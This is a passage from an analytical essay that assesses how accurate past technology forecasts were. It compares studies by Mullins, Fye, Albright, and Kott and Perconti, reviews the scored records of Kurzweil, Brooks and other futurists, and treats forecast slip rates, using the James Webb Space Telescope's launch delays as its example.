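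The same group had earlier scored forecasts about technology alone for the US Department of Defense. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that only two of the nine forecast attributes they tested, method and horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38% of the forecasts they scored with horizons of up to ten years were hits, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons. That project covered 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension covered 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). That article came out in May 2026 and its main evidence was fourteen years old, so little work on this scale seems to have followed.

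Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) reported in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that his panel judged about 45 of these forecasts accurate.

The highest rate, an average score of 0.76 out of 1, comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They drew 81 statements about the technology of ground warfare from five visions of warfare in 2020, all written in the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

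| Scored by | Forecasts | Horizon in years | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | 435, on many subjects | 10 or more | event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310, on technology | up to 10 | the same | about 38% |
| | | 11 or more | the same | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | panel's average grade of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
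| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 29 | a working system anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

### When arriving early counts as failure

Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and one went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the drone existed by 2020, but Mullins would count it as a failure because the hit window for a 24-year forecast made in 1996 opens in 2013.

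This rule was especially hard on one document. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published one of the first large Delphi surveys, with 82 respondents, about half of them from outside RAND. It included pictures of the world in 1984 and 2000. Mullins found 11 hits among 61 of its forecasts, an 18% hit rate by simple division, although her report prints 16%. Some of them turned out like this:

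| Forecast made in 1964 | Target date | When it happened | Signed date error | Mullins's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population of 4.3 billion | 1984 | 1979 | −5 | hit |
| Worldwide satellite relay system | 1984 | 1969 | −15 | miss |
| Rapid mobility changes ground warfare | 1984 | 1965 (helicopters in Vietnam) | −19 | miss |
| Automatic translation aids world communication | 1984 | 2009 | +25 | miss |
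| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | not by 2026 | at least +42 | miss |
| Primitive artificial life in the laboratory | 2000 | 2010 | +10 | hit |
| Fusion as a source of energy | 2000 | not by 2026 | at least +26 | miss |
| People land on Mars | 2000 | not by 2026 | at least +26 | miss |

It seems harsh to count the satellite forecast as a miss. Gordon and Helmer's respondents said that a relay system would be improving communication in 1984, and it was. Of the sixteen such statements about 1984 in Mullins's data, only three were scored as hits. Another four had come true before the window opened, and counting them as hits would raise the total to seven. That would be fair if "in 1984" described the year rather than predicted when each thing would first appear. The other nine are misses on either reading: eight had still not happened when the team checked, and automatic translation came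 25 years late.

The 76% for military forecasts is generous in other ways. The assessors counted a forecast as correct if a prototype had passed its tests, even if no army had bought it. They graded the statements by 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due. Some of the statements contradict each other. For example, one is that an electromagnetic gun will operate on an aerial gunship, and another is that electromagnetic guns will not be available on ground or air platforms. Including both made it very likely that one would be right. Other statements were easy, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided", because Soviet tanks were already firing laser-guided missiles in the 1980s.

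Kott and Perconti also give a still higher figure of 89%, which counts statements that pointed to a direction of research that had advanced and was still active. By that standard, a forecast of fusion power for 2000 would count as correct.

### Trends against experts

The most relevant result from these studies is that forecasts from trends did better than those from experts. Mullins sorted the 435 forecasts by method. "Models" are mostly computer models of the economy or of resources, and "gaming and scenarios" means working out hypothetical sequences of events. Two other groups had only seven and eight forecasts.

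| Method | Forecasts | Hits | Events with a date error | Average signed error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 52 | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 25 | −0.4 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 63 | −1.4 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 64 | −0.8 |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% | 19 | −6.3 |

The gap of 48% to 16% would be far too large to put down to chance if the forecasts were independent, but they came in batches. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts are from Gordon and Helmer's survey, so the "expert" row is essentially the record of one group of people asked in 1964 about Moon bases and universal vaccines. Half of the 80 trend forecasts are from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population growth. City populations change slowly, and most of the people who will be adults in twenty years are already alive. The ranking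 might well have been reversed if the RAND panel had forecast city populations and the UN's demographers had forecast Moon bases.

The results within the trend group suggest the same conclusion. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had 19 hits out of 28 (68%), the UN report 17 out of 40 (43%), and a report by the Food and Agriculture Organization 2 out of 10 (20%). Without the NASA document, the group's hit rate falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

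Nobody here applied both methods to the same questions, so researchers can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the subject. Backtests of extrapolation on cost data at least use the same method for many technologies.

Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that happened, while quantitative methods did best on dates. They inferred that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and trends are better at predicting when. Mullins's longer-range forecasts don't show this pattern. Only a third of the expert forecasts in her statistical analysis have a recorded date for the event, the lowest share of the five methods in the table, compared with two thirds for quantitative trends. Experts may predict the next five years well but the next thirty poorly, or the RAND panel may have had harder questions.

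### Were the dates too early or too late?

Mullins reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to put an event too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues report much the same for the long-range forecasts they studied.

A forecast's date error can be calculated only after the event has happened. After dropping 12 extreme outliers, Mullins had date errors for 236 of the remaining 423 forecasts. Those 236 events happened, on average, about one year earlier than forecast. That average excludes the other 187 forecasts, including those for the most overdue events.

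The expert forecasts show how much this can matter. After the outliers are gone there are 58 of them, and the 19 with a date error came about six years early on average. Taken alone, that figure would make the RAND panel look too pessimistic about technology. Yet most of the other 39 events had not happened at all. Suppose that only thirty of the 39 were still outstanding when the team checked, and that each was just sixteen years overdue, which is about the least possible for a target date of 2000. Suppose also that the remaining nine came as early as the first nineteen. The average over all 58 is then

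**(30 × 16 − 28 × 6.3) / 58 ≈ +5 years**

The panel was therefore at least five years too optimistic, although it had looked six years too pessimistic. The true figure must be higher, since many of the outstanding events had a target date of 1984, and it rises with each year they remain outstanding. This problem affects a median less than an average. More than half of the 58 events were still outstanding, so the median forecast was too optimistic, by an amount that nobody could yet state.

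The same bias affects any collection scored soon after its target dates. If a forecast made in 1964 predicted an event for 2000, scoring it in 2018 could show that the event came up to 36 years early, but no more than 18 years late. Some events happen after the scoring. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected molecular engineering to be able to correct hereditary defects by 2000. Mullins's team found no approved treatment in 2018, but in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor designed to correct his own mutation, so that forecast now has a date error of about +25 years. The panel also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The team judged in 2018 that none existed, but few people would deny that the AI models of 2026 fit the description.

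The optimism of the whole collection is harder to measure. If the 236 dated events were split evenly between early and late, and all of the other 187 were late, then 72% of the forecasts would have been too optimistic. That is an upper limit, because some of the 187 were wrong rather than late. For example, Kahn and Wiener forecast that African Americans would make up 75% of the population of Washington, D.C. in 2000, but their share fell. The outliers also complicate the estimate, since nine of the twelve that Mullins removed were early. Still, the claim that the errors balance out has no support once the missing events are counted.

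### Better than guessing?

Mullins also concludes that every method is more accurate than uninformed guessing. Her benchmark guesser would score a hit 21% of the time, but the expert forecasts scored only 17% after the removal of outliers, so her conclusion needs explaining.

Mullins's test assumed that a method is at least as good as guessing, and rejected that assumption only if the results were bad enough. The experts' results were not, because a method with a true hit rate of 21% would do this badly about 30% of the time. Mullins took the failure to reject the assumption as evidence for it, but the results are also consistent with a method slightly worse than guessing. With only 58 forecasts, the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

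An appendix to the study gives the experts nine hits out of 61 and a p-value of 0.04, which would mean that they did significantly worse than guessing. But the binomial formula gives about 0.15 for those numbers, so the 0.04 looks like a mistake. The other four large groups scored so far above 21% that a test in the right direction would clearly show that they beat the guesser.

They still had help from a low benchmark. Mullins got the 21% by averaging over horizons from 1 to 36 years, although no forecast in the collection had a horizon under ten. The hit window widens with the horizon, so a guesser does better on distant dates:

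| Horizon | Hits in Mullins's collection | Hits by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| more than 20 years | 36% | 23% to 38% |

This changes the meaning of another of Mullins's findings, that the horizon made no difference to accuracy. Hit rates were similar across horizons, but on this evidence the advantage of forecasting over guessing shrinks as the horizon lengthens. At ten years the forecasters did almost three times as well as a guesser. At thirty-three years, the horizon of Kahn and Wiener's book, a guesser would score 35%, and Mullins's scoring gave the book 12 hits out of 32, or 38%, which is hardly better. This agrees with Fye and colleagues, who saw the hit rate fall from about 38% to 14% even though they used the same widening window.

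The benchmark also has a flaw in the opposite direction. It assumes that every event will happen within a 59-year span, so it doesn't account for events that don't happen in that time, such as a Mars landing. A guesser facing the real list would therefore do worse than the table suggests. Nobody knows how far the two flaws cancel out, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages.

The smaller studies have a similar problem. To support its own high figure, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies* cites a study that scored a panel's 1981 judgments of 18 scenarios for mental health care. The panel expected nine to happen within thirty years and the other nine not to, and it was right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

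### Computers and everything else

In three separate collections, forecasts about computing, communication and related technologies were more accurate than the rest. In Albright's scoring, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but said they could not explain the difference from their data. Among the military forecasts, Kott and Perconti found that 38 statements about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare scored an average of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for 43 statements about weapons, vehicles and protection. A difference that large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how they treated half-right statements.

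Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication had visibly been getting more capable and cheaper for years, so forecasters only had to assume that these trends would continue. He adds that cheaper parts reinforce the trend by letting more people experiment and contribute. If he is right, these results support trend extrapolation, even though most of the forecasts came from people's judgement rather than a formula.

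The best- and worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list fit Albright's account fairly well. The panel gave its highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and multiple uses for lasers. It gave its lowest to human hibernation (listed twice), cheap and reasonably effective ballistic missile defence, and nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation. No trend in 1967 pointed towards human hibernation. But the highest-rated items are also much vaguer. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have been right in almost any future in which computers kept selling, and Albright could not adjust for this.

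Gordon and Helmer's survey suggests a limit to the pattern. Its respondents were too cautious about satellites and automated libraries, which Mullins dates to 1971. They were far too optimistic about automatic translation, teaching machines and machines that would make management decisions, all of which they expected by 1984. These are all information technologies, but those that mostly needed more capacity arrived earlier than forecast, while those that needed a machine to understand something arrived decades late or still didn't exist in 2018. A measured trend in computing power helps to date the first kind. Dating the second also requires knowing how much computing power understanding takes, which is the threshold problem again.

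Kahn and Wiener also gave some idea of their confidence, which forecasters rarely do. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their main list of a hundred. They gave another 25 "less likely" possibilities even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means a probability between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the main hundred above 83%. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict the future, and Muehlhauser allows that the 90 to 95% figure could mean something weaker, but he thinks on balance that they were hugely overconfident.

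### What Muehlhauser's objections leave standing

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study and was disappointed by it. He advises against drawing major conclusions from it, and thinks people can learn little from collections of old forecasts in general. His seven reasons include vague wording, unstated confidence and the lack of a baseline.

The facts are also often hard to establish, even when the forecast is precise. Kahn and Wiener predicted that the United States would have 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The team could not determine the outcome of about 43% of its usable forecasts, and the ones it did resolve may not be typical.

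He also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, because as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous of these exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. No one assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a difference in accuracy between two methods may have some other cause. His last reason is that a foundation deciding on grants, or anyone else forecasting today, has different questions and training from a RAND panel in 1964.

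Mullins's study wrongly treats every forecast as a guess at when something will first happen. In 1975 NASA correctly forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985, but Mullins's team marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972. Another forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the team scored a miss because the rate had passed 55% in 1985. According to the study, its data contain no negative forecasts, yet Muehlhauser found one, that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. He adds that many forecasts with no timing received a date error of zero. Those scores pull the average error towards zero and make the forecasters look more precise than they were.

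He thinks the best model for a proper study is Philip Tetlock's work on political and economic forecasts, in which experts gave probabilities for answers Tetlock defined in advance. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for those that mostly ran three to five years. Accuracy therefore fell much less over time than people usually claim when they cite Tetlock. But his work covers elections and budgets, not inventions, and its forecasts stop well short of thirty years.

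These objections invalidate the ranking of methods, which depended on who had been asked about what. They matter less for the finding that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti used different documents, judges and rules, and each compared computing with other fields under a single set of rules. A bad rule could make all of the scores too high or too low, but it would not obviously favour computing. Vaguer wording or easier questions could still have favoured it, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

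The range of low hit rates for dated inventions also holds up reasonably well. With the 30% window, the hit rate for long-horizon technology forecasts is 14% in one collection and 37% in the other. If those are roughly the right odds, four independent forecasts would all miss between 16% and 55% of the time, and the four failed dates for the molecular assembler were not even independent. Missing all four was an ordinary result for forecasts of that kind, and a reader of *Wired* in 1995 who knew the base rate would have had good reason to expect it.

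## The records of individual forecasters

Forecasters in general have a hit rate between 14% and 37%, but some individuals may do much better or worse. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most useful one to check, because he derives his dates from exponential trends. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that the price, performance and capacity of any information technology improve exponentially, and that when one way of building it reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, another replaces it and the exponential improvement continues. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he used this idea to describe life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. People have since scored his predictions several times, with results ranging from 7% to 94%.

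### Kurzweil's scores

In January 2010, Kurzweil replied to a blogger who had listed seven of his failed predictions for 2009. He said the book had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and another 13 would come true within a few years, as the science journalist John Rennie reports in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

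Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organized an outside check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers marked each one on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, gave harsher marks. Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 assessors for *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

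The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score in 2022, when he graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited the same list as evidence of 86% accuracy.

| Scorer | Statements | Due | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 2009 | 94%, counting "essentially correct" | 3%, counting those ten years off |
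| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86%, counting "essentially correct" | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% of marks true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Second volunteer group | 171 | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 2020 assessors | 105 | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
| Luu | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

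Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% cover different sets of predictions, so they are less contradictory than they look. Kurzweil scored only his predictions for 2009, while Luu's list includes many for 2019 and some from an earlier book.

The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. The book said that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, for a score of 50%. A scorer who, like Luu, requires every part of a prediction to be right would give it zero. Splitting raises the score whenever an author surrounds a bold claim with safe ones. In the 2019 set, the statement with the best average mark was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The assessors all agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. All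 five were about simulated people or sensations realistic enough to replace the real thing.

Luu also disputes how to add up the 2019 marks. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, noted that 12% of all marks were "true" and concluded that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu instead averaged the marks for each statement, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But averaging pulls a score towards the middle of the scale whenever assessors disagree. The same method rates only 32 statements (30%) as "false", although about half of all marks were "false". The 3% is the share of statements that nearly everyone thought were true, so it is no better an estimate than 12%. Luu's complaint that assessors skipped statements is stronger for 2009, when they made only about a third of the possible marks, than for 2019, when they made 86%.

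### Four predictions under different rules

The effect of the rules is easiest to see in single predictions. Armstrong's marks here come from a trial in which he scored ten predictions himself. The last column applies Mullins's 30% window, which runs from 2006 to 2012 for a forecast made in 1999 for 2009.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Others | 30% window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer does about a trillion calculations a second | correct | Luu: undefined | hit, if peak speed counts |
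| Supercomputers reach 20 quadrillion calculations a second | essentially correct | an unnamed critic: "laughably wrong" | hit, three years late |
| Cables are disappearing | correct | Armstrong: weakly true; Luu: no | no event to date |
| People create most text by dictation | partially correct | Armstrong: false | miss |

Kurzweil's prediction about a $1,000 computer is the closest here to a pure trend forecast. He budgeted $600 for a graphics card, $100 for a motherboard and $300 for everything else, and pointed to cards that reached about a trillion calculations a second. Luu concedes that this is technically true but considers peak speed, which real programs seldom reach, a silly measure of performance.

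Kurzweil and his critic were both right about the size of the error in his supercomputer forecast, because they measured it differently. In late 2010, a year after the target date, the world's fastest machine had about an eighth of the predicted speed. That is a large error if the forecast is judged by speed, but it is only three doublings, and IBM's Sequoia reached the predicted peak speed in 2012.

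The other two predictions concern what people do with the hardware. Kurzweil defended his prediction about cables by arguing that "disappearing" didn't mean "gone", so any growth in wireless equipment was enough. Luu answered that even in 2022 cables had not come close to disappearing. Kurzweil had also predicted that dictation would produce the majority of text. He admitted that it did not, but took partial credit because a dictation app had become popular in December 2009. Faster processors make dictation possible, but people also have to prefer talking to typing, and trends in computing power don't show when that will happen.

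Rennie thinks such loopholes make most of Kurzweil's predictions nearly unfalsifiable. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings by 2010. Rennie replies that if this only meant small devices would become popular, it had already happened, since smartphones were on sale in 2002. Kurzweil also insisted that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product, citing a projection that they would have about 6% of the market outside memory chips by 2015. Kurzweil cites a similar 6% projection in his defence.

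### Early, or wrong?

Kurzweil argues that being a few years early hardly matters, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he says, his view of the future will still have been "essentially correct". Some readers of Armstrong's results also thought Kurzweil might be wrong mainly about timing. One gave a 15% chance that his 2019 predictions were basically right but ten years early, and a 25% chance that they were basically right but everything would take twice as long as he thought.

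Some of them look better now. Luu marked false the prediction that by 2019 creative computers would be making art and music in every field. Programs that generate pictures on request became widely available in 2022, three years late but within the 30% window, which for a twenty-year forecast ran until 2025. Other predictions from the same chapter look no better. Kurzweil expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material of computing by 2019, but in 2026 chips are still made of silicon, so a uniform delay does not explain the misses.

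His dates have not all followed the same pattern. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. By 2016, according to Luu, he was giving 2029. The target date had moved 18 years in 15, a slip rate of 1.2. He had started from a gain of "almost a half a year every year", when the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which is little evidence of how long anyone can live. Life expectancy had also been rising in roughly a straight line, or more slowly, so the forecast's failure can't be attributed to the end of an exponential trend.

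His date for advanced nanotechnology has been steadier. In 2006 he said Drexler's ideas would be fully realized in a couple of decades, and in 2010 he called large-scale construction from molecules a technology of the "middle to late 2020s". That period ends in a few years, so the forecast cannot yet be called wrong. His interim forecast did worse. He expected that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom and carrying their own computers. He marked this "partially correct", citing chips with features 30 nanometres wide and experiments that placed single atoms. That mark is generous, since neither is an autonomous machine.

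### Futurists and science-fiction writers

Kurzweil was not unusually inaccurate for a futurist by Luu's standards. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and Patrick Dixon, a business writer, scored 10% on a 1998 one. Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid handpicking failures. Most of the others in the sample made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score meaningfully.

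Some of their errors involved extrapolating trends. Dixon saw correctly that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. In 1970 Alvin Toffler listed the speed of travel among his accelerating trends, with speeds rising from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958, and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. That trend stopped, and airliners in 2026 cruise at about the same speed as those of 1970.

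For contrast, Luu picked some better forecasters from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on software predictions he made in 2004. Luu attributes the difference to detailed knowledge of the subject. That is plausible, but Yegge mostly looked only five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him because he already seemed accurate, so comparing him with a list of famous futurists can't show how much expertise helps.

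Karnofsky wanted a sample that didn't favour good forecasters, so he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. Arb searched 475 files, which covered about a third of the three men's nonfiction and none of their fiction. Asimov and Clarke got roughly half of their long-range predictions right, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Most of these predictions were for thirty or more years ahead. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke and hardly at all by Heinlein, but concluded that the overall record looked "fine".

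Luu objects that Karnofsky left out predictions that Arb had classed as ambiguous or near misses. If 40 of 100 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, leaving out the near misses gives a score of 50%, while counting them as misses gives 40%. Luu also disputes individual rulings. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage that only asks whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy, and another that says computers "may well" be used to foster creativity, though no outcome could have proved either passage wrong. But Luu finds that even with stricter marking, all three writers score well above the futurists he reviewed.

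### A sceptic's scorecard

Skeptics also publish dated predictions. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2020) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that the predictions take three forms: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

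In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his 2018 predictions held up pretty well but were slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers had thought him very pessimistic at the time. Even his cautious replies to the head of SpaceX about the company's next large rocket, for example, proved too hopeful. One of his best predictions was that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. Large language models fit this well, since the paper behind them appeared in 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the big thing would be.

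The form of Brooks's predictions helps his record. "No earlier than 2023" counts as correct if the event hasn't happened by then, even if it comes in 2060 or never. A forecaster can therefore get many predictions right by naming years that are too early. The predictions where Brooks gave both an earliest and a latest year are a better test, because he could be wrong in either direction.

He also had to add a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but depend on hidden human help. His main example is driverless taxis that rely on guidance from remote staff. Kurzweil would probably count such cases as correct, so two honest people could disagree about them for years.

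Brooks was most surprised by the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by January 2026. He puts the growth at 38% a year, which means doubling about every two years. His score didn't suffer because he had made no prediction about it. He also came close to predicting that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly dropped the idea because he knew too little about the subject. A public scorecard omits bad guesses like this one that a forecaster considers but decides not to publish.

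Brooks extrapolates too. By his account, the largest number factored by a digital quantum computer went from 4 bits in 2001 to 35 bits in 2024, and at that rate it could take another 500 years to reach the 1,024-bit numbers used in encryption. Each extra bit doubles the size of the number, so this is 31 doublings in 23 years, with 989 still to go. The formula for a target date in fact gives about 730 years:

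**(23 / 31) × (1,024 − 35) ≈ 734 years**

But the choice of quantity decides the answer. If the trend is in the number of bits, the increase from 4 to 35 is only 3.1 doublings, one every 7.4 years, and going from 35 to 1,024 takes another 4.9:

**7.4 × 4.9 ≈ 36 years**

The same two measurements therefore put the milestone either around 2060 or after 2700, even though both calculations assume exponential growth. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and either could turn out wrong if engineers found a better way to correct errors.

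### Experts who were too late

*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's reading rather than a count of predictions, suggests that informed opinion almost always underestimates what technology will eventually be able to do, and that futurists judge feasibility much better but often expect advances too soon. If so, a critic who calls molecular assemblers infeasible could be wrong even if their supporters got every date wrong.

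The philosopher Toby Ord and Yudkowsky cite well-known cases in which experts underestimated how soon a technology would arrive. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next day and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and in December 1942 he ran the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, a signed date error of −48 years.

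A LessWrong user who examined these cases in a 2020 reply on the forum suggested that they might be weaker evidence than they seem. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard and helped to provoke his idea, so the timing was not pure coincidence. Other readers objected that if an expert's denial can set off the discovery that refutes it, technology is even harder to predict. The user largely accepted the point, but doubted that such provocation is common enough to make expert forecasts usually wrong.

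Fermi's case is also weak because, when a colleague asked what he meant by "remote", he said about 10%, and a single outcome can't show that he was badly calibrated. Wright made his remark privately, when he was discouraged after a disappointing season with his gliders. Rutherford is the best of the three examples because he spoke publicly, in his own field, and without stating any doubt.

People remember all three dismissals because they were so wrong, and nobody has collected the confident ones that held up. The cases show that a technology can arrive very soon after an expert rules it out, but not how often this happens. The RAND survey is better evidence because Gordon and Helmer recorded the panel's forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, and the panel's errors went in both directions.

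### What a personal scorecard can show

The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets when Luu looked at them. He mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, in one case offering odds of 100 to 1. He was lucky to win his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left on 31 January 2020. His record is strong evidence that he knows which bets to accept, but it is little help in predicting what will be invented, because with his method he would not predict a big change until it was already very likely.

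Kurzweil's supporters argue that his low score is respectable given how bold his predictions are. Luu replies that the predictions Kurzweil got right were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants. Someone who is right about 7 of 40 safe predictions doesn't become a better forecaster by adding 22 bold ones that all fail.

A baseline of the kind Muehlhauser asks for is still missing. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* recalled marking the predictions he agreed with in the margins of Kurzweil's book when he was in high school. A few hundred copies marked this way would provide that baseline. Another reader suggested checking the judges by showing half of them each prediction and the other half its opposite. If the percentages of the two groups who call their version true add up to more than 100%, the wording is vague enough for people to agree with either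 version.

Without such checks, the overall percentage means little, and comparisons within one person's record are more useful. Armstrong used the same five-point scale for two sets of predictions from the same book. The share of marks that were "true" or "weakly true" fell from 42% for ten-year predictions to about 24% for twenty-year ones. Different people did the marking, and the earlier set had an extra two years to come true, so the exact difference is uncertain. But one would expect a decline from someone who overestimates growth rates, because that error compounds every year.

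## Milestones forecast again and again

For most of the forecasts that researchers have scored, someone named a year once and a judge later marked it right or wrong. To tell whether a milestone is getting nearer, we need more than one forecast of it, such as Kurzweil's two dates for when life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year.

Plotting each forecast's target date against the year the forecast was made shows how the date moves. The slope of the line through the points is the slip rate.

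Suppose the latest forecast puts the milestone *R* years away, and the slip rate stays at *s*. The wait then shrinks by only 1 − *s* years each year, so

**years until the milestone = *R* / (1 − *s*)**

If the latest forecast puts the milestone ten years away, a slip rate of 0.5 means a wait of twenty years, and a slip rate of 0.9 means a wait of a hundred. At a rate of 1 or more, the milestone never arrives. A small error in a slip rate near 1 therefore changes the expected date enormously.

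### A telescope that was late until it launched

NASA began developing the James Webb Space Telescope in 1996 and soon planned to launch it in 2007. Explain xkcd's fan-written page on xkcd web comic number 2014 lists the launch dates that followed.

| Period | Planned launch at the start | Planned launch at the end | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2002 | 2007 | 2010 | 0.6 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 1.0 |
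| 2006 to 2008 | 2014 | 2014 | 0 |
| 2008 to 2011 | 2014 | 2018 | 1.3 |
| 2011 to 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 0.2 |
| 2017 to 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2.0 |
| June 2018 to December 2021 | March 2021 | launched December 2021 | 0.2 |

Between 1997 and 2018, the telescope's planned launch date moved back 14 years in 21, a slip rate of 0.67 years per year. The delays came in bursts, so someone who looked at only part of the record could have concluded that the delays were over (from 2006 to 2008) or that the telescope would never launch (from 2017 to 2018).

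In 2018 the comic's author, Randall Munroe, drew a straight line through the announced dates and got a slope of about two thirds. NASA was then planning to launch in March 2021, 2.75 years away, so the formula gives 2.75 / (1 − 2/3), or about eight more years, which put the launch in late 2026. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, nine months after NASA's date and almost five years before the extrapolated one.

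The straight line did not account for how much work was left. *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, attributes the early delays to technical and management problems, the contractor's performance and low financial reserves. By early 2020 engineers had fully assembled the telescope and mainly had to test it. They could list the remaining steps, and although some went wrong, there were fewer left to go wrong. In the last five weeks before launch, NASA postponed it three times, by four days, two days and one day.

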